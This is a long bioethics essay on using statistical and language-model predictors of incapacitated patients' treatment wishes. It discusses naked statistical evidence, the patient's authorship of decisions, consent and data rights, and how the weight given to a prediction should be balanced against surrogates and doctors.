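In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) compares the PPP to a standard legal puzzle. A blue bus hits a woman's car, and the only dispute is who owns the bus. One company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and a second runs the rest. A fairly reliable witness says the bus belonged to the second company. If the witness names the right company 80% of the time, there is still a 96% chance the bus belonged to the first. A civil court normally has to find only that a claim is more likely than not, yet most American courts would not hold the first company liable. Lawyers call the 99% "naked" statistical evidence, and they want evidence about this particular accident to go with it, such as a second witness.

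Sharadin then imagines a hospital policy of giving palliative care to a patient whose advance directive refuses it, because 99.94% of people with the same demographic characteristics want it. The doctors may well be right about what the patient wants. If only 1% of the people who want palliative care sign a refusal by mistake, about 94% of those in this group who sign one want the care. The patient still seems to have a complaint, even if the doctors probably chose the right treatment.

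Perhaps the complaint is that the doctors are treating the patient's preference as if group membership had caused it. Sharadin sets out this explanation but is inclined to reject it. A dinner guest who learns that listeners to NPR, an American public radio network, tend to prefer wine to ale can sensibly bring wine to a host who listens to it, without thinking that listening to NPR caused the host's preference. Telling the host "Well, I know you listen to NPR!" may sound insulting, but the guest can remove the insult by explaining that they wanted to bring something the host would like. Sharadin concludes only that if naked statistics trouble us in court, they should also trouble us in hospital.

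However, the directive in the hospital example is a choice as well as evidence of a preference, so overriding it may be wrong whatever evidence the doctors use. S left no directive, so the argument against using statistics is weaker in her case.

The courts' reluctance also has an explanation that doesn't depend on causes. The first company would run 99% of the blue buses even if another company's bus had hit the car, but a witness would probably have given different testimony in that case. Similarly, a PPP that uses only S's age, sex and marital status would make the same prediction whether or not she agreed with most women like her. It would be wrong about everyone in the minority, and nobody could tell from its predictions who they were. This is a weakness in accuracy, and more personal evidence would reduce it.

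Choosing which group to use is also a practical problem. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that developers must choose which facts to include and how to weigh them, and that several reasonable models may disagree. Suppose 70% of women in their twenties would refuse the tube, but 60% of people with devout parents would accept it. If S belongs to both groups, the prediction about her depends on how the developers weigh these facts. They could look only at young women with devout parents, but every fact they add leaves fewer people to compare her with.

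### Reasons the patient would accept

The philosopher Stephen John agrees that using a correlation implies nothing about causes. But he first objected in 2014 that respecting patients means deciding for them on grounds they would accept as reasons. He gives the example of a woman who grew up in a church, thought about its teachings and decided they were true. She might happily let an algorithm work out her wishes from her religion. But if she never thinks of herself in terms of her age, a prediction based on age doesn't fit how she sees herself, even if it is correct. A PPP would normally use both her religion and her age.

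John thinks this explains why many people would prefer a husband or sister to decide for them even if a PPP were right more often. Relatives at least try to reason as the patient would. John might prefer his son to choose his birthday present by trying to think as John does, rather than by asking Amazon's Alexa. But John accepts that giving patients what they want is also part of respecting them, so his objection counts against using a PPP but doesn't rule it out.

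In 2022, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied that a fact can predict a patient's choice without being a reason for it. If people born in the American Midwest tend to refuse aggressive treatment, a Midwestern birthplace is evidence that a patient would refuse it, whether or not it is a good reason to refuse. Their example is an unconscious patient called Tilquin, who was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it. If her surrogate enters it into the PPP, the prediction has a 75% chance of matching what she would want, compared with 55% if he leaves it out. Leaving it out respects one of her wishes, but if surrogates did the same for 100 patients like her, 20 more of them would get a treatment they would not have chosen.

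Jardas and colleagues also reject the comparison with the bus company. A court presumes that a defendant is not liable, and the evidence has to overcome that presumption. They argue that there is usually no such presumption when nobody knows what a patient wants and no treatment is clearly better. This argument is less convincing for resuscitation, which doctors normally attempt unless there is a reason not to, and perhaps also for S, since the tube is already keeping her alive. Their stronger point is that relatives can add what they know about the patient, unless the hospital follows the PPP automatically. Statistics would be the only evidence mainly for patients who have no friends or relatives, and there may be no better evidence for them.

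The reply is effective against the idea that relatives use a better kind of evidence. S's mother might reason that young women want to live, and S's husband that nobody would want to live like this. Both are generalizations about other people, drawn from a small and unrepresentative set of acquaintances. Relatives also start from their own wishes. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* describes an experiment that tracked people's mouse movements as they chose for someone else. They often moved towards the option they wanted themselves before correcting towards the one the other person would want. A patient who would object to a prediction based on her age would presumably also object to one based on her husband's tastes.

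Jardas and colleagues are less persuasive when they suggest that most people care only about accuracy. They imagine a game show in which a couple wins a million dollars if one spouse correctly guesses all of the other's treatment preferences. Most contestants would want their spouse to use whatever method worked best. But the show pays only for correct guesses, so the example leaves out anything else people might care about.

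Using race as a predictor is harder to defend. *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (Sharadin, 2024) compares the PPP to a system that sentences criminals partly according to how often people of their race reoffend. Many people would object to such a system even if it predicted reoffending more accurately. They would probably also object if a hospital withheld life support partly because of a patient's race, whether or not the patient had ever mentioned race. This is a good reason to exclude a few predictors for everyone and accept some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't justify excluding every fact that a patient wouldn't have given as a reason.

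### Do the patient's own words solve the problem?

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 partly to answer these objections. It would base its predictions on S's own emails, answers and past choices, so they could be right even if she was unlike other 26-year-old women. Patients could also exclude material that no longer reflected their views, such as social media posts more than ten years old. By John's standard, an email about dreading dependence is much better evidence than a date of birth. But Earp and colleagues would also use purchasing and browsing histories, and few people would accept what they had bought as a reason to stop feeding them.

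A model that uses personal material still has to generalize from other people. Suppose S once wrote that her grandmother's last months were "no life". To infer from this that she would refuse a feeding tube, a model must have learned, mostly from text by others, how people who write such things tend to choose. Her husband would make the same inference from people he has known. Funer and Hempeler point out that even a prediction based on extensive personal data is an inference from correlations. So a PPP and a P4 differ in degree. Both generalize from other people, but a P4 can use facts that better distinguish S from the rest of her group.

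A model trained on S's record may still fail to use it. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that a fine-tuned model could give the most common view in its original training text in the patient's favourite phrases. The stereotyping that researchers have measured in digital twins makes this a realistic worry. Developers can check for it by asking the model the same question without S's record. If it gives an 85% chance of refusal without the record and 87% with it, the record has hardly affected the prediction. Her doctors should then tell the family that the figure is based mostly on people in general.

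### Changed wording and invented reasons

In a response to the P4 proposal in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Sharadin doubts that training a system to predict the next word prepares it to predict medical choices. He notes that models of the atmosphere also make predictions, but nobody expects them to predict what a patient wants. The comparison is too strong, because people write about illness and death, and language models can predict survey answers fairly well when the record covers similar subjects.

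His concern about wording is harder to dismiss. He cites research from 2022 in which models were more likely to give inaccurate information when a question suggested that the user was uneducated. If a P4 had the same fault, the prediction about S could depend on which relative typed the question. Fine-tuning can also change which wordings work, so developers might have to test each patient's model separately. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but the best simulations in Park and colleagues' study still overreacted to small changes in a scenario.

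Starke and Jox argue that doctors would not rely on a relative whose answer for or against life support depended on the wording of the question. Developers can at least test a model for this problem within minutes by asking it the same question in 50 different ways. If the answer reverses in 20 of them, the system should report that it cannot tell what S would want.

Invented reasons are harder to detect. If asked why S would refuse the tube, a P4 might answer in her style that she couldn't bear for her mother to watch her fade as her grandmother had. S may have written something like this, or the model may have produced it because it is the sort of thing she might write. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure that the explanation matches whatever led to the prediction. Developers could even add such explanations in response to John's objection, since they make a prediction appear to rest on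 the patient's own reasons.

Developers could require the model to cite a passage from the record for each reason it gives, and have a separate program confirm that the passage exists. They could then delete the passage and run the prediction again. If the prediction stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that passage, unless other passages in the record contain the same information. This test takes little compute when the record is in the prompt, but a fine-tuned model must be retrained without the passage, which is a good reason to prefer prompting.

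Even a genuine quotation may not show why something mattered to S. Starke and Jox hold that respecting patients requires understanding and applying their personal reasoning, which comes from a rich experience of them as people. Gligorov and Randall's response has the title *Respect for Autonomy Requires a Mental Model*, while the subtitle of Herington and Kluger's *Parrots at the Bedside* calls language models "stochastic strangers". Similar objections recur in the 16 publications reviewed by Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

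Earp and colleagues think this holds a P4 to a higher standard than relatives. If S had recently told her husband that she would refuse a feeding tube, doctors would accept his report even if he had no idea why. They would, but he would only be passing on her decision. Her reasons matter more in situations she never discussed, and researchers can test a model directly on those. A person who dreads pain and a person who dreads being a burden might both refuse a ventilator, yet disagree about a painless treatment that requires constant care at home. Researchers can test whether a model predicts both choices more easily than they can test whether it understands either person.

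### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a P4 has no good use, whatever the record contains. A P4 is supposed to predict accurately and base its predictions on the patient's own expressed values. If the record contains the relevant values, people can examine them directly, and the P4 is unnecessary. If it doesn't, the P4's predictions can only be guesses or rest on correlations found in other people, so it is unhelpful and seems more personal than it is. Marchegiani imagines a model that predicts a patient would refuse life support because the patient often orders Chinese food and watches horror films.

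Marchegiani's main example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. Her doctors would learn more from her message than from a P4's one-line answer, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious.

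In another version, Alice had belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She had recently confided her doubts to a friend but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she was afraid of being judged. A fine-tuned model would probably give the view she had expressed most often. Giving extra weight to private or recent messages wouldn't help, since both views appear in recent private messages.

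Marchegiani proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever" instead, which would search the record without predicting anything. Software would convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. It would convert the doctors' question in the same way and find the passages with the most similar lists. The doctors and family would see these passages word for word, sorted into those for and against treatment, with the date and source of each. If the record contained nothing relevant, the retriever might return nothing or unrelated passages, but not a confident, made-up answer.

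When the record contains a clear statement, quoting it is plainly better than giving an unexplained prediction. But as Marchegiani acknowledges, exact quotations could violate privacy by revealing an affair or a friend's secrets. In Alice's case, they would show her family the doubts she had been hiding.

A retriever also relies on generalizations. In Marchegiani's sample results, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears among the evidence that she might not have wanted life-sustaining treatment. That inference depends on an assumption about what organ donors tend to want, and many of them presumably want doctors to do everything possible to save them first.

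The dilemma is weakest when a record contains many small clues. Suppose S's emails include ten passing remarks, about privacy, hospitals, an uncle's stroke and so on, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the tube as from someone who would accept it. If the chance of refusal starts at 50%, one remark raises it to only 57%, and a retriever might reasonably leave it out. But if the remarks are independent, their ratios multiply, so all ten raise the odds of refusal to 1.3¹⁰, or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance.

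Marchegiani could answer that a retriever can find all ten remarks. But S's family would still have to combine them, and people combine evidence inconsistently, as Goldberg's psychologists did. Her husband and parents might also each notice the remarks that supported what they already believed. A model could therefore be useful even though the family could read all the evidence themselves.

But the remarks may not be independent. If S wrote all ten during one gloomy week, they might provide only as much evidence as two independent remarks, and the chance of refusal would be 63%. A model that treated them as independent would be badly overconfident. The closest evidence that small clues help comes from Park and colleagues' interviews, which improved predictions by about five points even on questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied in the transcript. This gives some support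 to pooling weak evidence, but the gain was modest, and the questions came from a general survey.

Developers could also combine searching with predicting. Marchegiani argues that Park and colleagues' results are poor evidence for a P4, because their model read each interview in its prompt, and years of someone's messages would probably not fit. But a search could select the relevant passages, and a model could then read them with their dates and recipients and give a probability alongside the quotations. S's doctors could show her family the passages, the prediction made without them and the prediction made with them. If the prediction was 85% without the passages and 40% with them, the family would know which of her words to discuss. If it was 85% without them and 84% with them, reading the passages might still help the family, but the model would have given them little more than a PPP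 would.

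## Does a person have a right to author the decisions made in their name?

Suppose the hospital's model combined S's own words into predictions that were never wrong. Her doctors would then know that she would refuse the feeding tube if she could wake for an hour and decide. But she would not have refused it, because refusing is something a person does, and predicting an act correctly does not perform it. If a man stays home on election day, a pollster's knowledge of exactly how he would have voted does not count as a vote.

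Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1990) makes this point about advance directives, calling them "performative, not merely evidentiary" in a passage that Funer and Hempeler quote. Suppose S had written "no feeding tubes" in her diary and had also signed a directive saying so. Both would be evidence of what she wanted, and the diary might be more candid, but only the directive would be an instruction. A prediction is like the diary, because it only gives other people a reason to believe something about her. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, predictions "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship".

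A right of authorship is therefore a right to settle certain questions by choosing. People can believe in this right and still think predictions are accurate, and accept that somebody has to decide for S, who can't exercise the right now and left no instruction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to decide the same way. A perfectly accurate prediction would resolve only the factual question.

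### A perfect predictor and a patient who can answer

Suppose a surgeon wants to remove a man's gallbladder. The man is awake and has the capacity to consent, and a model that is never wrong predicts that he will. Asking him would take ten minutes. Hardly anyone would let the surgeon skip the question, even though she already knows the answer.

The surgeon should ask the man partly because the conversation lets him learn about the operation and think it over. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, notes that a predictor doesn't help patients understand their options or form a decision. Even if he has already read everything about the operation, and the model predicts what he would say after the fullest possible discussion, the surgeon should still ask, because she needs his permission and he hasn't given it. Lillehammer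 describes a common view of autonomy on which not seeking people's consent fails to respect them as agents. On this view, the surgeon would wrong the man even if he was delighted with the result. She would also wrong him if the model predicted a refusal and she cancelled the operation without asking him.

People sometimes act on consent they have only predicted. Someone might break an absent neighbour's window to put out a fire. The neighbour hasn't given permission, but her likely agreement helps to justify breaking the window because nobody can reach her. If she were standing on the lawn, they would have to ask her. S, like the absent neighbour, can't be asked. The surgeon's case shows that a prediction can't replace a choice the patient is able to make, but it doesn't show how much a prediction should count when no choice is possible.

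A hospital with an accurate predictor might want to use it even on patients who can choose for themselves. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) warns that predictors raise the question of whether to overrule the considered preferences of capable patients, though it doesn't recommend doing so. The temptation would be greater with a predictor designed to find a person's underlying values. Earp and colleagues now say the P4 should do this, rather than simply predict the choice a person would in fact make. In their example, a patient has such a morbid fear of needles that he could never have agreed to intravenous drugs, but their P4 would favour the drugs because they fit everything else he cared about.

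That may well be the kinder decision, but it isn't the one he would have made. If he had capacity and refused, his doctors would have to accept the refusal. A P4 of this design therefore doesn't always predict what the patient would decide, and a doctor who tells the family "this is what he would have chosen" could be wrong. The designers should at least make the system report both predictions when they differ.

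### Can a prediction serve the autonomy of someone who cannot choose?

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that a P4 cannot meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost capacity. He also argues that respecting autonomy takes more than delivering the "right" treatment. He thinks developers should instead defend the technology on the grounds that it could honour a patient's unique identity and make decisions less of a burden for relatives.

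Annoni supports the first claim by considering patients who still have capacity. If matching a patient's presumed values is enough to respect the autonomy of someone who is unconscious, it should also be enough for someone who is awake. A doctor could then secretly give a capable patient a placebo without violating their autonomy, as long as the doctor reasonably assumed the patient would prefer it. But this plainly does violate the patient's autonomy, so Annoni concludes that matching someone's values does not amount to respecting their autonomy.

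Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that it matters whether the patient can choose. A capable patient's choice has clear priority, and the secret placebo undermines it. For an unconscious patient, doctors have to look for other expressions of the autonomy the patient once had. On this account, respect for autonomy comes in degrees that follow the usual order of standards, so even a decision based on inferred values respects it more than one based on best interests.

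They add that much ordinary medicine would fail Annoni's standard, which they describe as explicit and specific consent given by the patient in person. Their examples are broad consent to the use of tissue samples in later research, repeat prescriptions, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, and advance directives, which can't cover every situation.

The reply defeats the placebo argument, since a rule for people who can't choose needn't apply to people who can. The list of ordinary practices is less convincing. A person who signs a directive, donates tissue or starts a course of tablets has authorized later decisions, even if only in general terms or long ago. These examples show that consent can be old and vague, but not that a decision can respect someone's autonomy when the person did nothing to authorize it, which is S's situation. Emergency treatment is the only example where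 the person authorized nothing, and doctors can justify it by the benefit to the patient.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "autonomy". The German survey distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty, which requires that patients decide, from autonomy as authenticity, which requires that decisions fit who they are. Prediction can help with authenticity but not with sovereignty, and a husband's guess doesn't help with sovereignty either. Annoni's "honouring a patient's unique identity" sounds very much like authenticity.

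The choice of word has a practical consequence, because respect for a patient's autonomy usually comes before the patient's best interests. If a predicted refusal counts as an expression of S's autonomy, it outranks her doctors' view that the tube is good for her. If it only honours her identity, they may weigh it against that view, and a prediction of 60% might not be enough to override it. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (2025) describes an intermediate position, argued by Brudney, that the moral relevance of what a patient would choose depends on where the patient falls on four "axes of authenticity", one of which concerns unity over time. A prediction about a man who held the same convictions for fifty years would then deserve more weight than a prediction made with equal confidence about S, whose views at 26 might still have been forming.

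### Helping people to state their wishes first

Funer and Hempeler prefer a stated wish to a predicted one because it is usually better evidence of what the person wants and because stating it is an act of self-determination. The first reason can fail if a directive is ten years old or the person misunderstood the treatment when writing it, since a good model with last month's messages might then be more reliable. The second reason still applies in such cases, though it weakens if the person never understood what they were signing. So accuracy alone can't show that predictions should replace directives.

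From this, Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes as into predicting them. Some tools for this already exist, such as the DiAD app, which simulates the quality of life a person might have in future and helps them record what they would want. Language models could explain treatments in simpler words, point out contradictions in a draft directive or remind a doctor to start the conversation. Funer and Hempeler think predictions could also help people form their wishes. One proposed "resuscitation decision algorithm" would tell users what percentage of people like them would want resuscitation if the chance of leaving hospital alive was over 30%, and users would then decide for themselves.

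Earp and colleagues answer that campaigns for advance care planning have had limited success despite decades of effort. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that such planning makes care at the end of life more likely to match patients' goals. This is a serious objection to relying on directives alone, but it also counts against the more accurate versions of a P4, which need much the same effort from the patient. The best records come from interviews and direct questions about treatment, and someone willing to spend half an hour answering them could sign the answers as a directive. A P4 adds most for people who would never answer such questions or sign a directive, but it has only the weaker kind of record for them. Funer and Hempeler accept that such patients will always exist and that a predictor could help them.

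### Caring how the decision is made

Some people care about who decides for them, or by what method, as well as which treatment they get. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) describes Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say if he loses capacity. He then has a severe brain haemorrhage. He would have refused life support but never told anyone. His mother guesses this correctly, while the rest of the family believe he would want to stay alive. If the hospital excludes her, as Adam would wish, he gets the treatment he would have refused.

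Mainz argues that there is no general reason to rank patients' preferences about which treatment they receive above their preferences about how it is chosen. Jardas and colleagues had defended using a patient preference predictor (PPP) by default, partly because a survey suggested that most patients care more about getting the treatment they want than about how others choose it. But in another study Mainz cites, roughly 15% of patients would prefer that doctors not use a PPP. Using one by default would go against these patients' wishes even when it predicted their treatment choices correctly.

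Adam's case supports using a predictor. If the hospital used one that took no evidence from his mother, he could get the treatment he wanted and have the decision made the way he wanted. These two wishes conflict for someone who objects to the predictor itself.

A predictor could help identify such people. S may have written to a friend that she would hate a computer to have any part in a decision about her life, and a model could find that message and estimate how strongly she felt. But asking the model whether she would object to its use is itself a use she might object to. Mainz notes that this leads to a regress, since the hospital would then need to know whether she minded a model answering that question, and so on. The model's answer may also be biased, because digital twins tend to favour algorithms.

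In practice, the hospital can stop the regress by asking people while they are well. Few people will have any view about the third or fourth step, and respecting the objectors' wishes wouldn't affect the other patients. Suppose a predictor raised the share of patients who got the treatment they would have chosen from 68% to 78%, and the hospital didn't use it for the 15% who objected. The overall figure would be 0.85 × 78% + 0.15 × 68% = 76.5%. That is 1.5 percentage points lower than if the hospital used the predictor for everyone, and the difference would come entirely from the patients who had objected.

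When nobody has asked a patient whether they would accept a model's prediction of their judgment, the least intrusive method is for a person to search the patient's record for objections before anyone runs a prediction. Finding none would tell us little about whether S would object, because S probably never heard of such a system.

### Does permission make a prediction the patient's own?

A patient who names her husband as her surrogate doesn't choose the treatments he will later accept or refuse, and may be surprised by some of them. His decisions still have authority because she gave him the authority to make them. Brock's *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates* describes court-appointed guardians similarly, with their authority resting on how the court appointed them rather than what they decide.

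Someone could appoint a model by signing a statement that doctors should follow its predictions. She would then have authorized the resulting treatment, but it would be misleading to say that she had chosen it, because she chose only the method. If she instructed her doctors to settle an evenly balanced question by tossing a coin, she would likewise have authorized the outcome, even though a coin toss uses no information about her. A method's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether she has authorized it.

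Appointing a model is also stranger than appointing a husband, who can ask the doctors questions, admit when he doesn't know what to do, change his mind when the facts change, and be held responsible. The hospital may replace the language model within a year. Before signing, a patient would therefore need to know how often the model is wrong about people like her, what it predicts for her in some typical cases, and whether her permission covers later versions. Her permission should also state whether doctors must follow the prediction or only consider it.

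The patient could go further and approve the actual predictions. Ballantyne and Style suggested using a P4 to fill in a draft directive, which the person would then edit. *Beyond presumed autonomy* (Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025) proposed a similar "personalised living will". Suppose the draft states that S would refuse a feeding tube after six months without awareness. If she changes six months to three and signs, the result is an ordinary directive, even though a machine wrote the first draft.

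However, she could check only so many situations before losing patience. If she approved the model's answers for 30 situations and later faced a different one, the model would have to predict again. The 30 approved answers would be excellent evidence of what she would decide, but the new prediction would have her authority only if she had also permitted the model to answer for situations she hadn't checked.

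### What the permission should cover

Earp and colleagues want people to consent to the use of each type of data separately and in advance. S might allow her medical notes and a questionnaire but forbid her social media posts, and they would respect her choice even if the posts improved the predictions. They also point out that a hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so the data doesn't have to leave the building.

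A local model would protect S from outside companies but not from her relatives. Her husband could ask it whether she had been happy with him. Earp and colleagues suggest limiting users to questions that developers have tested. This is mainly meant to prevent misuse and misinterpretation, but it would also protect her privacy. Her emails would also contain other people's secrets, and S can't consent on behalf of the friends who wrote to her.

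Permission means little if the person can't see what they have permitted. S would learn nothing from reading the model's numerical weights, so a useful right of inspection would let her read the record, ask the model about treatment, and see which passages affected its answers. She might then find a factual error, such as her sister's message filed under her name, or an answer she disagreed with.

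Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that a person would refuse a ventilator, and she replies that she would accept one. If her reply is only evidence, the developers could add it to her record, which might lower the figure to 40%. But if she means it as an instruction, it settles the matter, so the system should store it as a directive and stop predicting her answer. The right to correct a model therefore has to include the right to overrule it, even when the model might predict her choice better than she can.

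What developers must do to honor a person's right to delete their digital twin depends on how they built it. If they kept the person's record in the prompt, they can delete the record, but if they fine-tuned a model on it, they must also retrain the model or discard its weights. They must do the same with any backup copies. A person who has withdrawn permission should be able to trust that no twin remains in a hospital archive for a worried relative to restore.

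S gave no permission before she lost capacity. For such patients, Earp and colleagues would either let a surrogate consent, within the law, to the use of private data or limit the model to material already public. Using only public material will probably make the predictions less accurate, and S didn't publish it for this purpose. A surrogate who consents is making another substituted judgment, about what S would have let people read.

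In a divided family, whoever controls the record may also control the prediction. S's husband might offer her private messages to him, while her parents might offer the letters she wrote home as a student. The hospital could reduce this problem by having them agree on the sources before anybody sees a prediction, and by reporting how the prediction changes without each side's material. If they can't agree on the sources, a prediction is unlikely to settle their dispute about the tube.

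### When the model changes the person

People who consult a model of themselves may come to choose what it predicts. A patient who has never thought about ventilators reads the model's prediction that she would refuse one, finds that this sounds like her, and signs the refusal. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools for care planning could nudge users towards particular values or treatments. If the model is then trained on her signed answer, it will predict refusal with more confidence, and its next prediction may push her further in the same direction.

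Showing people a model's prediction before they decide would make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of the choices people would make unaided, and in 30% of the remaining cases, people go along with the prediction once they see it. Agreement rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 79%, though the model still correctly predicts only 70% of unaided choices.

Daus, in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, has a different worry, that patients and surrogates who leave thinking about death to a P4 may lose some of their integrity, even if its predictions are better than theirs. He argues that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most, and that contemplating death helps them do this. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding. Most people never write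 a directive, so many patients may have little reflection to lose, and a draft directive could first prompt them to reflect. The worry is more plausible for surrogates, who at present can hardly avoid thinking about the patient's death and what the patient valued.

A decision influenced by a sister's advice or a novel can still be fully the person's own. It matters whether the person could have rejected the suggestion and had some reason for accepting it. A model's suggestion may be harder to reject than a sister's opinion if it is presented as a fact about who the person already is. A sensible precaution is to have people write down their own answer before they see the prediction, and to keep both. Developers should also mark any answer given after seeing a prediction, so that they don't mistake the model's influence for new evidence of the person's judgment.

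Researchers could measure the effect with hypothetical treatment questions. Before answering, a third of the participants would see the model's real prediction, a third would see the opposite prediction, and the rest would see no prediction. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards. If the reversed predictions shifted people's answers as much as the real ones, the participants would be deferring to the model rather than recognizing themselves in its predictions.

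## When should the prediction give way to the patient, the family or the doctors?

Suppose S's doctors run a predictor, and it gives an 80% chance that she would refuse the feeding tube. Her husband agrees and her parents don't. The hospital needs a rule for how much weight to give the prediction relative to the views of the people at her bedside. Proposals range from letting the family ignore the prediction to using it in place of their judgment.

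### From discussion aid to replacement

Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for a PPP. As a discussion aid, the prediction is information that the surrogate and the doctors can weigh as they like. As a "weak default", it determines the treatment unless the surrogate objects. As a "strong default", it determines the treatment unless there are compelling reasons to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

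If S's parents were her surrogates, they could ignore the prediction under the first rule and reject it without giving a reason under the second. Under the third, they would need evidence to reject it, such as a letter in which she said she would want every chance. The first two rules differ when nobody objects, because under the second the prediction then stands by default. An exhausted father who doubts the model but can't say why may accept a decision he would never have made himself.

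Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, suggest treating the prediction as a weak default that relatives can accept if they are unsure and reject if they are confident. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who helped develop the P4 proposal, told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could give the predictions some weight without following them blindly.

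Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, would give Lamanna and Byrne's autonomy algorithm sole authority over the treatment of adults who have lost capacity, named no decision maker and left no directive that covers the treatment. This would apply only if the patients' data revealed the relevant preferences, and patients could opt out in advance. Hospitals would introduce the algorithm gradually, at first using it alongside relatives, and an independent board would check it for bias.

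Hubbard and Greenblum start from the reasons for choosing relatives as surrogates, which are that relatives supposedly know the patient best and act on the patient's preferences instead of their own. If an algorithm did both better, the same reasons would favour the algorithm. Their evidence that it could is a study in which a program judged people's personalities more accurately than their spouses did once it had 300 of their Facebook "likes". But judging personality is very different from predicting treatment choices, and the later tests on Facebook posts were much less encouraging. An algorithm also has no wishes of its own to project onto the patient, but Hubbard and Greenblum worry that a for-profit developer could steer it towards expensive treatments.

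Hubbard and Greenblum also consider the objection that overruling families would damage something valuable in close relationships. They reply that if this value could outweigh an accurate prediction, it could also outweigh the patient's own choice, which they consider absurd. This reply fails if a choice has an authority that a prediction lacks, because a family's claim could then be strong enough to override a prediction of the patient's choice but too weak to override the choice itself. Hubbard and Greenblum also say that relatives who disagree with the algorithm would need to provide evidence. If that evidence could change the outcome, the "sole authority" they propose would work much like Rid and Wendler's strong default.

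### The surrogate's own authority

Hubbard and Greenblum quote the philosopher Daniel Brudney, who wrote in 2009 that surrogates decide because they are thought to know the patient best, and that without this advantage there might not be enough reason to let them decide. The philosophers Hilde Lindemann and James Lindemann Nelson argued in 2014 that this view of the surrogate's role contains two mistakes.

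The first assumption is that someone who knows a patient well must know which treatment the patient would choose. S's husband may know what frightened her and how she treated people who were ill, but not what she would say about a feeding tube. The second assumption is that a good decision has to match the choice the patient would have made. If both assumptions are wrong, the 68% average doesn't show that surrogates do their job badly, and comparing them with a predictor would judge them by the wrong standard.

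Their authority could instead rest on responsibility, since S's husband has to answer for the decision and live with it, and a model does not. Lindemann (2018) returned to the surrogate's right to decide in *The Intimate Responsibility of Surrogate Decision-Making*, a reply to Brudney. Basing authority on responsibility is most plausible when the patient had no settled preference for the surrogate to follow. It is harder to accept when the patient's wishes were clear. If S had often told her husband that she would refuse a feeding tube, his love for her and his responsibility would not entitle him to insist on one.

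Responsibility also doesn't settle who should decide for S, because her husband and her parents are all close to her. Brock observes in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to act as Surrogates* that the grounds of a relative's authority come into question when people disagree about the decision or who should make it.

Kim argues that entrusting relatives with decisions is itself an exercise of autonomy, which is a different reason to defer to the surrogate. A woman who names her husband may want him to report what she would choose, or she may want him to use his own judgment. If she wants the latter, doctors who overrule him because a model predicts her choice better are disregarding a decision she actually made. The argument is strongest when the patient has named the surrogate. S never named anyone, so her husband can say only that marriage usually involves this kind of trust.

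### What patients and surrogates want

Shalowitz and colleagues asked in 2007 whether patients care more about who makes the decision or about what the decision is. Patients seem to differ widely. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that answer for the patient's own good. Of the patients, 39% chose no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. Any single rule would go against the wishes of many patients.

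Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) found more support for leaving the decision to others. They asked patients whether doctors should follow their stated preference about resuscitation or let their family and physician decide. Of 646 seriously ill patients, 78% chose family and physician, as did 71% of 513 patients aged 80 or over. But the question offered only two options, and some patients who made this choice may have expected their families to follow their stated preference.

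*Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* found that 66.1% of 822 respondents who had not named a surrogate wanted their family to decide, and 33.9% wanted their doctors to. Among respondents who had named one, 21.8% still preferred doctors. The most common reason for choosing relatives was the belief that they knew which treatments the patient wanted. Patients who chose relatives for this reason might change their minds if they learned how often relatives are wrong, but those who simply trust their relatives to decide would have no reason to.

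Howard and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 patients said they would want doctors and relatives to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. But the survey described a predictor that would contribute to a shared decision, so it is weak evidence that patients would accept one in place of their families.

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But 24 said the surrogate should decide whether and how to use it, typically because the surrogate is responsible for the decision. Five feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny patients expensive care.

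Two of the five people who did not support the predictor thought surrogates should choose what is medically best, not what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction wouldn't change their minds. Clinicians recruited the participants from four hospitals in American cities, so the numbers can't show how common these views are.

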